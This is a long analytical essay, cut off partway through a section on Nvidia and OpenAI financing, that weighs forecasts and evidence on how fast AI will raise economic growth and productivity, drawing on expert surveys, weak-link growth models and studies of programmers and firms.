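The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents took eight hours on average to complete it. They were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Coefficient Giving, effective altruism's largest funder, paid for the research. The results go against what many effective altruists expect, so the funding is no reason to doubt the economists' caution.

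The sample is a better reason for doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper, describes the 69 as "leading economists". But only two came from the pool of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, and 63% had never published in one of the top five economics journals. About 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but this can't correct for other differences between people who will spend eight hours on such a survey and those who won't.

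Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030:

- **Slow:** AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer-service agents, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

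An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how quickly people would adopt it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth.

| Group | Late 2020s | Late 2020s, if progress is rapid | Late 2040s | Late 2040s, if progress is rapid |
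|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues calculate that these differences would add up to an economy 25% larger in 2050 under the economists' rapid scenario than under their ordinary forecast. But no group's median forecast came near the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI discuss. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the economists thought it 80% likely that growth would be between 1% and 7% a year.

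Under rapid AI progress, the economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, a share last seen in the 1930s. Their growth forecast was modest partly because fewer people would be working. Their median forecast for labour productivity growth in this scenario was 4.0%, half a percentage point higher than for GDP.

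Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to do so measurably. The economists also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance in the economists' forecasts. For growth in the late 2020s, disagreement about which scenario would come true accounted for 0.3% of the variance, while disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues concluded that economists disagree mainly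 about what capable AI would do to the economy.

The first figure is so small because the median economist expected rapid progress to add only 0.7 points to growth compared with moderate progress. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more, but moving from 6.7% to 20% raises a growth forecast by only about 0.1 points. Among people who expected rapid AI progress to bring growth of 30%, the same disagreement would move forecasts by several points.

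The split also somewhat overstates how much of the disagreement is about economics. The researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the resulting difference in their forecasts therefore counts as disagreement about economics. On the survey's medians, this could explain a gap of about a quarter of a point between two typical economists. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have imagined different things under the same label, and may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical data shown on the screen.

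A second survey supports their conclusion. In February 2026, members of the LEAP forecasting panel thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. So news about AI's abilities seems to have little effect on growth forecasts. Based on the survey's medians, even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast for the late 2020s by only 0.8 percentage points.

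The 16.1% and the 0.3% describe only economists, so they don't measure the gap between economists and effective altruists. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and an economic explosion soon after disagrees with the economists on both points.

### How growth could explode

The argument for much faster growth starts from a fact about ideas that the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory: any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas a building gets more crowded with each person who moves in. Suppose an economy doubles its workers and machines. It can build a copy of every factory, which doubles output. It also has twice as many researchers, and their discoveries make all the factories more productive, so output more than doubles. A common way to write this is

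Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α) and dA/dt = q × R^λ × A^φ,

where Y is output, A is the stock of ideas, K is capital, L is labour, R is research effort and q is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, in the sense that the same effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains.

At present, human labour limits this process. A richer economy can buy more machines but not more workers, and population grows by a few per cent a year at most. If AI could do all the work, including research, a company could add workers by buying chips. More output would pay for more AI researchers, who would find more ideas, which would raise output again. This loop runs through the whole economy, whereas the one in *AI 2027* runs mainly inside AI companies.

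A worked example shows how growth would accelerate. Once machines do everything, output is B × K, where B is the amount that one unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose the economy invests a fifth of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at

0.2 × B − 0.05.

If B is 0.4, capital grows by 3% a year. If better ideas double B to 0.8, capital grows by 11% a year, and if they double B again, it grows by 27%. Output grows at least as fast. In an economy that still needs human workers, a single such improvement raises growth only temporarily, because each extra machine has fewer people to work with. In *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones writes that AI's effect on research is arguably its most important for the economy, because it could change the rate of growth.

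In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated how likely AI is to cause explosive growth. They defined this as growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Ten years at that rate would expand the economy about as much as ninety years at 2%. Assuming that AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%. Besiroglu was associate director of Epoch, and Clancy, the sceptic, worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

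Besiroglu argued that history supports the case for faster growth. Growth sped up after farming began and again after the Industrial Revolution, as larger populations produced more ideas. On this view, electricity and computers did not speed it up because they could not replace the people who come up with ideas. Clancy accepted that a feedback loop between ideas and growth is possible but doubted that AI would complete it.

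### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, include the loop in their model but find that growth still accelerates slowly because of weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. However well the shuttle's other parts worked, they could not make up for the failed seals.

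Economists measure how far one task can make up for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one task can replace another entirely. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Take an economy with two equally weighted tasks, designing houses and building them. If X is the amount of design and Z is the amount of building, output is

Y = (½ × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × Z^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

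With σ = 0.5 this becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/X + 0.5/Z).

With one unit of each task, output is 1. If AI doubles the amount of design, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5) = 1.33. If AI produces ten times as much design, output is 1.82. If it produces an infinite amount, the first term disappears and output only doubles, to 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, because people still have to build the houses.

More generally, if tasks that make up a share s of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

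(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table applies this formula to larger shares. Its last column assumes that people initially did all the work, and that everyone whose task AI takes over moves to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks that become infinitely productive | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.5, if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 1.8 times | 4 times | 16 times |
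| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Most of the gain in output comes from automating the last tasks. With σ at 0.5, automating the first half of the tasks doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. An economy can therefore automate most of its work and still look fairly ordinary, then change very quickly as it automates the rest.

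Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to real industries. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would make the country about 2% richer with σ at 0.5. If AI took over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18% at their preferred σ of 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a more pessimistic estimate from Jones, in which automating half of all inputs adds 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

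The 18% doesn't count the work that displaced office workers would do next. They now earn a third of GDP, and many of them could eventually care for patients or build houses. The last column of the table shows an upper limit on this effect, because it assumes that anyone can do any job equally well.

The value of σ matters most when AI is strong. When AI automates 99% of tasks, output rises sevenfold if σ is 0.3 and a hundredfold if it is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Those studies estimate that elasticity at between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper bound for σ, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks.

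They also cite the history of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about computers that people had to program and operate, but weaker evidence about AI that could also do the operator's job.

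### Clancy and Besiroglu on the speed of automation

Clancy used a weak-link model of research, in which inventing things requires many different tasks and none can be skipped. Suppose good ideas get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more work every year, while machines take over 1% of the tasks every year. The people this frees can move to the remaining tasks, giving each 1% more workers. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2%.

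Clancy's model explains why past automation did not speed up growth, which puzzles people who expect an explosion. Since 1870, machines have taken over a huge amount of work, and electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet have arrived, yet average income in the United States has kept growing by about 2% a year. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at that rate. In Clancy's model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches 100%.

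Besiroglu replied that even partial automation could be enough. If AI could do three-quarters of tasks, he expected output to rise 10- to 100-fold, because companies could run enormous numbers of digital workers and people could concentrate on the remaining tasks. Under the weak-link formula, if AI makes 75% of tasks infinitely productive and every displaced worker moves to the other 25%, output rises 16-fold with σ at 0.5 and about sevenfold with σ at 0.3. Besiroglu's range requires a σ between about 0.4 and 0.7. His claim is optimistic, since that is higher than Jones and Tonetti's value, but not absurd, since it is within the range of the studies they cite.

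Whether a 16-fold rise counts as an explosion depends on how long it takes. Over 15 years, it means growth of 20% a year, which meets the definition. Over 30 years, it means just under 10% a year, and over a century 2.8%, which few people would notice. The two men's disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI will take over tasks.

Besiroglu had a good reason to expect automation to be quick. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and engineers had to design them and reorganise factories around them. A general AI could take over many tasks at once, and companies could improve it by buying more computing power. Besiroglu said that the computation used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade and grown 100-million-fold. (Doubling every six months for a decade gives only a millionfold increase, so one of these figures must be wrong.) He thought AI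 would go from automating 20% of tasks to 90% within a few decades. Clancy pointed out that this growth in computation had not yet sped up the economy.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. New drugs need trials, buildings need planning permission and lawyers need licences. Some jobs leave no records for a machine to learn from, and audiences still pay to see people perform. In politics and advertising, rivals with equally good AI might cancel out each other's gains.

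In reply to several of these points, Besiroglu said that engineers could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that governments would have strong reasons to relax rules that were holding back so much growth. Clancy objected that these answers were speculative. He also said that explosive growth could be prevented without any single bottleneck being responsible, because different ones would hold back different industries. Prices would collapse in the industries that AI transformed, and those industries would end up as a small part of GDP, so the slow industries would limit overall growth.

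AI's progress since 2023 supports Besiroglu on speed, but much of the most impressive progress has been in mathematics and programming, where Clancy's bottlenecks hardly apply. A proof needs no raw materials, clinical trials or building permits. A rapid rise in approved drugs or finished houses would be much stronger evidence against Clancy.

Clancy also doubted that economic models could make reliable forecasts so far outside past experience. This is a fair objection to confident predictions of 20% growth, but it applies equally to a model that estimates an 18% gain from automating all cognitive work.

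### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti try to settle the question of speed by measuring past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how automated each one was in different years. For the private business sector, the share of automated tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machine productivity on automated tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity on the tasks still done by people. If automation had stopped in 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity.

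They call this a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If machines actually took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their conclusion that automation drove most past growth is therefore much less certain than the weak-links argument.

They then run the model forward in two simulations. The first assumes that AI continues the pattern of the private business sector. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The forecast of 4% more output by 2040, which Coey quotes, comes from this simulation. The second assumes that the whole economy starts to automate like the computer industry, where the gap between machines and workers was 9.5 points. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a talk with newer numbers, growth in this case reaches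 13% a year by 2040. In the March version of the model, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The difference between the two simulations comes from a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (growth in workers' productivity within tasks + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth of the economy.

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. In the first simulation, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, so Φ is roughly (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1. In the second, they take over 4% a year, and Φ is about 2. Φ reaches 1 when machines take over about 1.75% a year, which is very close to the rate in the first simulation, so the model does not firmly rule out an explosion even if AI is nothing special. A more precise calculation for the first simulation puts Φ at 0.95, which implies that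 growth eventually approaches 19% a year. But because Φ is so close to 1, this takes far longer than a century. For anyone alive today, when growth accelerates matters more than whether the model technically explodes.

### Whether the past is a guide to AI

Coey objects to Jones and Tonetti's reliance on past data and also identifies several things their model leaves out. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would focus their research on the tasks holding them back. The model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI speeding up AI research. It also has no digital workers that companies can add as quickly as they can pay for them. And AI might make research more productive, which would raise λ and φ. Coey concedes that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

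Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the industry data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. The post predicts that robots will match typical human workers at general labour around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Energy and some other things would still limit growth, but human labour mostly would not, so the value of σ for human tasks would no longer matter.

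That conclusion follows from the forecast about robots, and Jones and Tonetti would accept the logic, since their own model also predicts explosive growth once machines can do everything. But they disagree with the post about when that will happen. They think tasks such as comforting a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class will need people for at least several decades. The post expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It cites METR's measurements in support, but those cover software work and provide very little evidence about tasks like these.

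The economists answer the charge that they assume AI will resemble the past with their second simulation, in which the whole economy improves as fast as computers have. Even with this drastic break from history, income takes about 40 years to become infinite. The simulation is a good answer to the complaint that they assumed slow automation, but a weaker one to Coey, because it still has no research aimed at bottlenecks and no separate loop for AI research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes another recent model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Weak links therefore don't rule out an explosion in theory, and the models differ on how fast automation has to be.

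Actual growth has so far been closer to the first simulation. The second starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7% a year, about twice what the United States has achieved since then. If AI does bring a break with the past, it has started later than in that simulation. The slower growth is stronger evidence against the simulation's dates than against its logic, because gains in a weak-link economy arrive late.

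Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, so he does not dismiss it as hype, and he thinks people should use the intervening years to prepare. In the paper behind the talk, he argues that weak links could even make the dangers arrive sooner. Large benefits have to wait until AI has strengthened nearly every link, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. For that reason, Jones thinks spending $100 billion on AI safety is easy to justify, even though his model shows growth of 2.5% in 2075.

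## What AI has done to output at work so far

If weak links limit AI's effect on the economy, the gains from AI should shrink at each step from a single task to a whole firm to GDP. Programming is the best place to check this, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

### Programmers who felt faster than they were

Early trials found that AI made software developers more productive. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time they took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three company trials covering 4,867 developers. Those with an early code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks.

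METR then ran a trial on real work and got the opposite result (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 jobs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They had to define each job before the flip, so they could not make AI look better by splitting a job into several smaller ones. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models from early 2025.

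The developers' jobs took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%, so the economists were no more sceptical than the people who build AI.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, because much better tools have replaced those of early 2025. The setting was also hard for AI, with strict quality standards and developers who already knew the code very well. But the gap of 39 percentage points between what developers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

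METR ran a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals ranged from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made refusing easier by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

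A study can miss most of the gain from AI if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The true saving is 26%, but the study will measure only 10% if the developer withholds those two tasks. METR cannot tell how much of the real gain its figures miss.

### From faster tasks to more valuable work

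People who save time on a task do not necessarily produce more value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. At the median, they reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needs one.

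Even the lower figures may be too high. The median respondent recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also looked at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

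AI also speeds up only part of a job. In February, METR estimated from the records of seven of its technical staff that AI had made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. If AI makes 30% of a week's work ten times as fast, the week's work takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 times as long. Workers are then 1.37 times as productive if they spend the time saved on more work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume they do.

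### A company that doubled its output of code

The best evidence for a large gain comes from a software company where, in June 2025, the chief technology officer ordered a doubling of productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

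AI's share of that increase is uncertain. When He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, to remove company-wide trends, the gain fell to 1.46-fold. Two other methods compare people who have adopted AI only with people who have not yet adopted it. These gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

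The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. The gain was 44% in projects begun since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could have been due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI did not help with mature code in early 2025.

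Code review became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it kept up mostly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. This solves the problem if the AI reviewers are good enough; otherwise, the company will later have to deal with faults and with code that nobody understands. He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, but their data do not cover defects or how easy the code is to maintain.

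The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for the industry. They also did not measure how useful the extra code was.

### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code becomes software that people use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. They compared autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of a program published for people to use.

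| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

Developers who used all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as much code but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Some of the extra code is padding, because agents write longer code than people do, but padding does not explain why releases grew so much less than commits.

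Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-link model to the autocomplete figures and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. In the standard form of such a model, if the amount of work arriving from the previous stage is multiplied by X and people do no more than before, the output of a stage is multiplied by

(0.75 × X^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

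If X is infinite, this comes to 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. After five such stages, releases would rise by about 9%. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, so they must also be helping at later stages, such as preparing and combining changes. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the process. They call the model highly stylised, and they fitted its two numbers to only a handful of data points.

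Consumers have hardly responded to the increase in new iPhone apps. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no spare time to look for them, in which case better AI programmers will not help.

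These figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because they leave out software that companies write for their own use and count each release once, however many improvements it contains. Still, they are a reason not to treat the volume of code as a measure of output.

### Wide but shallow use in firms

Most firms do not write software, and many do not use AI at all. About 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). By December 2026 the share was a quarter overall and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

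Surveys of executives give much higher figures. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers, carried out by central banks and a university between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks, and large firms are more likely than small ones to say yes, so the reported rate of AI use depends heavily on the question and on which firms are sampled.

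The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in July 2026 that the managers in that survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and that more than 80% said it had no measurable effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Those three years began before capable agents existed, so the answers reflect early chatbots more than the tools of late 2026.

A newer survey by two regional Federal Reserve banks found more optimism. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that American executives already see productivity gains and expect larger ones, but that measured gains lag behind the gains they perceive. The programmers in METR's first trial also overestimated how much AI helped them. The executives' gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The net effect on jobs was small.

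Most companies do not see the benefit in their accounts. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% reported any effect on operating profit, no higher a share than before. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that the chief economist of Apollo Global, an investment firm, wrote in October that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry.

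These figures support the hype critique's claims about investors' returns more than its claims about output, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers. McKinsey's 37% also gives a company with a tiny gain the same weight as one with a huge gain, so the benefits could be growing while the share stays flat.

### The official figures

The official measure of American labour productivity is output per hour worked outside farming and government. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes the quarter's pace lasts a whole year, so productivity rose by about 0.9% in those three months. The first estimate for the second quarter was 1.4%, Newsroom America reported in August. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew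 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Nobody can identify AI's contribution from a number that moves by 2.2 points from one quarter to the next, especially if the contribution is as small as Acemoglu forecasts. Statisticians also revise the figures. After a large upward revision early in 2026, the economist Alex Imas changed his mind and wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI gains were starting to show in the national data.

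Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, examined the same question in the summer and disagreed. They accept that productivity growth has risen in recent years, but find that most of the rise came before generative AI spread. This is a strong argument, since a technology cannot have caused an improvement that began before people used it, but it does not rule out a small recent contribution from AI. The economists expect AI's eventual effects to be large.

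Comparing industries is a better test of AI's effect than looking at the national total. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries, such as information and finance, than in less exposed ones, such as construction and hospitality. But the gap has been fairly steady over time, and it should have widened if AI were the cause.

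The official figures could also understate the gains. Statisticians often estimate a service's output from its revenue, so if AI makes legal advice better and cheaper, measured output may fall even though people are getting more. On the other hand, building data centres can raise economic growth without any gain in output at work.

Employment data are just as hard to interpret. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) said in February that the United States had created almost no jobs over the past year. Barr added that the labour force had barely grown either, so the lack of new jobs is not in itself a sign that AI is replacing people. In July, Soto and colleagues found overall unemployment still moderate by historical standards. They cite early evidence that AI is affecting young workers, mainly because firms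 are hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them.

The lack of a visible boom does not favour either camp, because neither expected one yet. It counts only against predictions of a boom by 2026. The AI experts and the economists in Karger's survey gave the same median growth forecast for the late 2020s, and Todd also expected no large effect on GDP by now.

### Two explanations for a delay

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". His remark became known as the productivity paradox. The usual explanation is that computers raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work, trained their staff and let more people make decisions. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, decades after large firms bought their first computers.

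Nicholas Bloom of Stanford told Yicai that major technologies, from the steam engine to the internet, had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years and usually took more than ten to have one. ChatGPT is four years old. On this account, most of the gains from AI are still to come. They should appear first in firms that have reorganized their work around it, and economic growth should stay near its usual rate until many firms have done so.

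Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a more specific explanation, the productivity J-curve. Reorganising a firm is an investment, like building a factory, but official statistics mostly do not count it as one. They include the hours people spend on it but not what those hours produce.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, or $10 million in all. For one year, five of them stop their normal work to redesign the business around AI. The firm's output falls to $9.5 million, and its measured productivity falls by 5%, although the five have made something valuable. The next year all 100 return to normal work and each produces 10% more than before the redesign, so output is $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16% that year, although the real improvement is 10%. On a graph, the dip followed by the steep rise looks like a J.

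If the J-curve is right, today's productivity figures are too low, and the figures during a later boom will be too high. Brynjolfsson expects such a boom and has bet on it against the economist Robert Gordon.

The J-curve has probably lowered measured growth only slightly so far. Uncounted work lowers measured growth only while firms are doing more of it each year. If it rose from nothing to 1% of output in one year and then stayed there, it would lower measured growth by one point in that year and not at all afterwards. Firms whose managers use AI for 1.5 hours a week are unlikely to be reorganising on a large scale. Baslandze and colleagues also find that most adopters rent what they need from AI providers and invest little themselves. But firms have to do their own reorganising, so most of the J-curve's dip may still be ahead.

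### Telling a delay from a lasting shortfall

Under both explanations, gains grow as people and firms learn to use AI. A study by He and colleagues found some support for this. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, but the gain reached 1.5-fold after three months and twofold after nine. However, the models also improved during those months, and the study could not separate the effect of better models from that of learning.

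Demirer and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of better models from that of practice. Developers who took up autocomplete in 2022 used the same underlying model for months, and their gains did not grow after an initial burst. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gains levelled off and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model. This suggests that better models contributed more than practice, at least for individual programmers. If that also holds for firms, gains will follow AI's capabilities more closely than the history of computers implies, which would favour the exponential view. But a hospital or a bank needs years to change how it works, far longer than the afternoon a programmer needs to switch to a new model.

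The shortfall in output would look temporary if productivity in highly exposed industries pulled further ahead of the rest, and firms that reorganised early pulled ahead of their competitors. In software, releases and the use of new apps would also start to catch up with the amount of code. The shortfall would look lasting if adoption deepened and firms finished reorganising, but the productivity gap between industries stayed the same and further increases in code brought few extra releases.

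The explanation also needs a deadline. If AI follows Bloom's rule of ten years or more, its effects should be visible from about 2032. Economists who then asked for another decade would make the mistake Bouchard warned effective altruists against.

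## Nvidia, OpenAI and circular financing

Most companies that use AI have seen little effect on their profits so far, but Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, has doubled its sales in a year. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. These sales show that customers are spending heavily on AI, but sceptics say some of them are paying with money that came from Nvidia.

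Vendor financing means that a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees the debts of its customer. Car makers, for example, have long lent people the money to buy their cars. Financing becomes circular when companies that trade with each other also fund each other, so that money can return to the company it came from. Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI are the best-known case, and the sums reported in headlines have been very different from those in the contracts.

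### From a letter of intent to a signed guarantee

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a non-binding letter of intent. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as the data centres opened, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia puts the full cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Joshua Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. Its investment would therefore have covered a sixth to a fifth of the cost. Much of the total would have come back to Nvidia as payment for chips.

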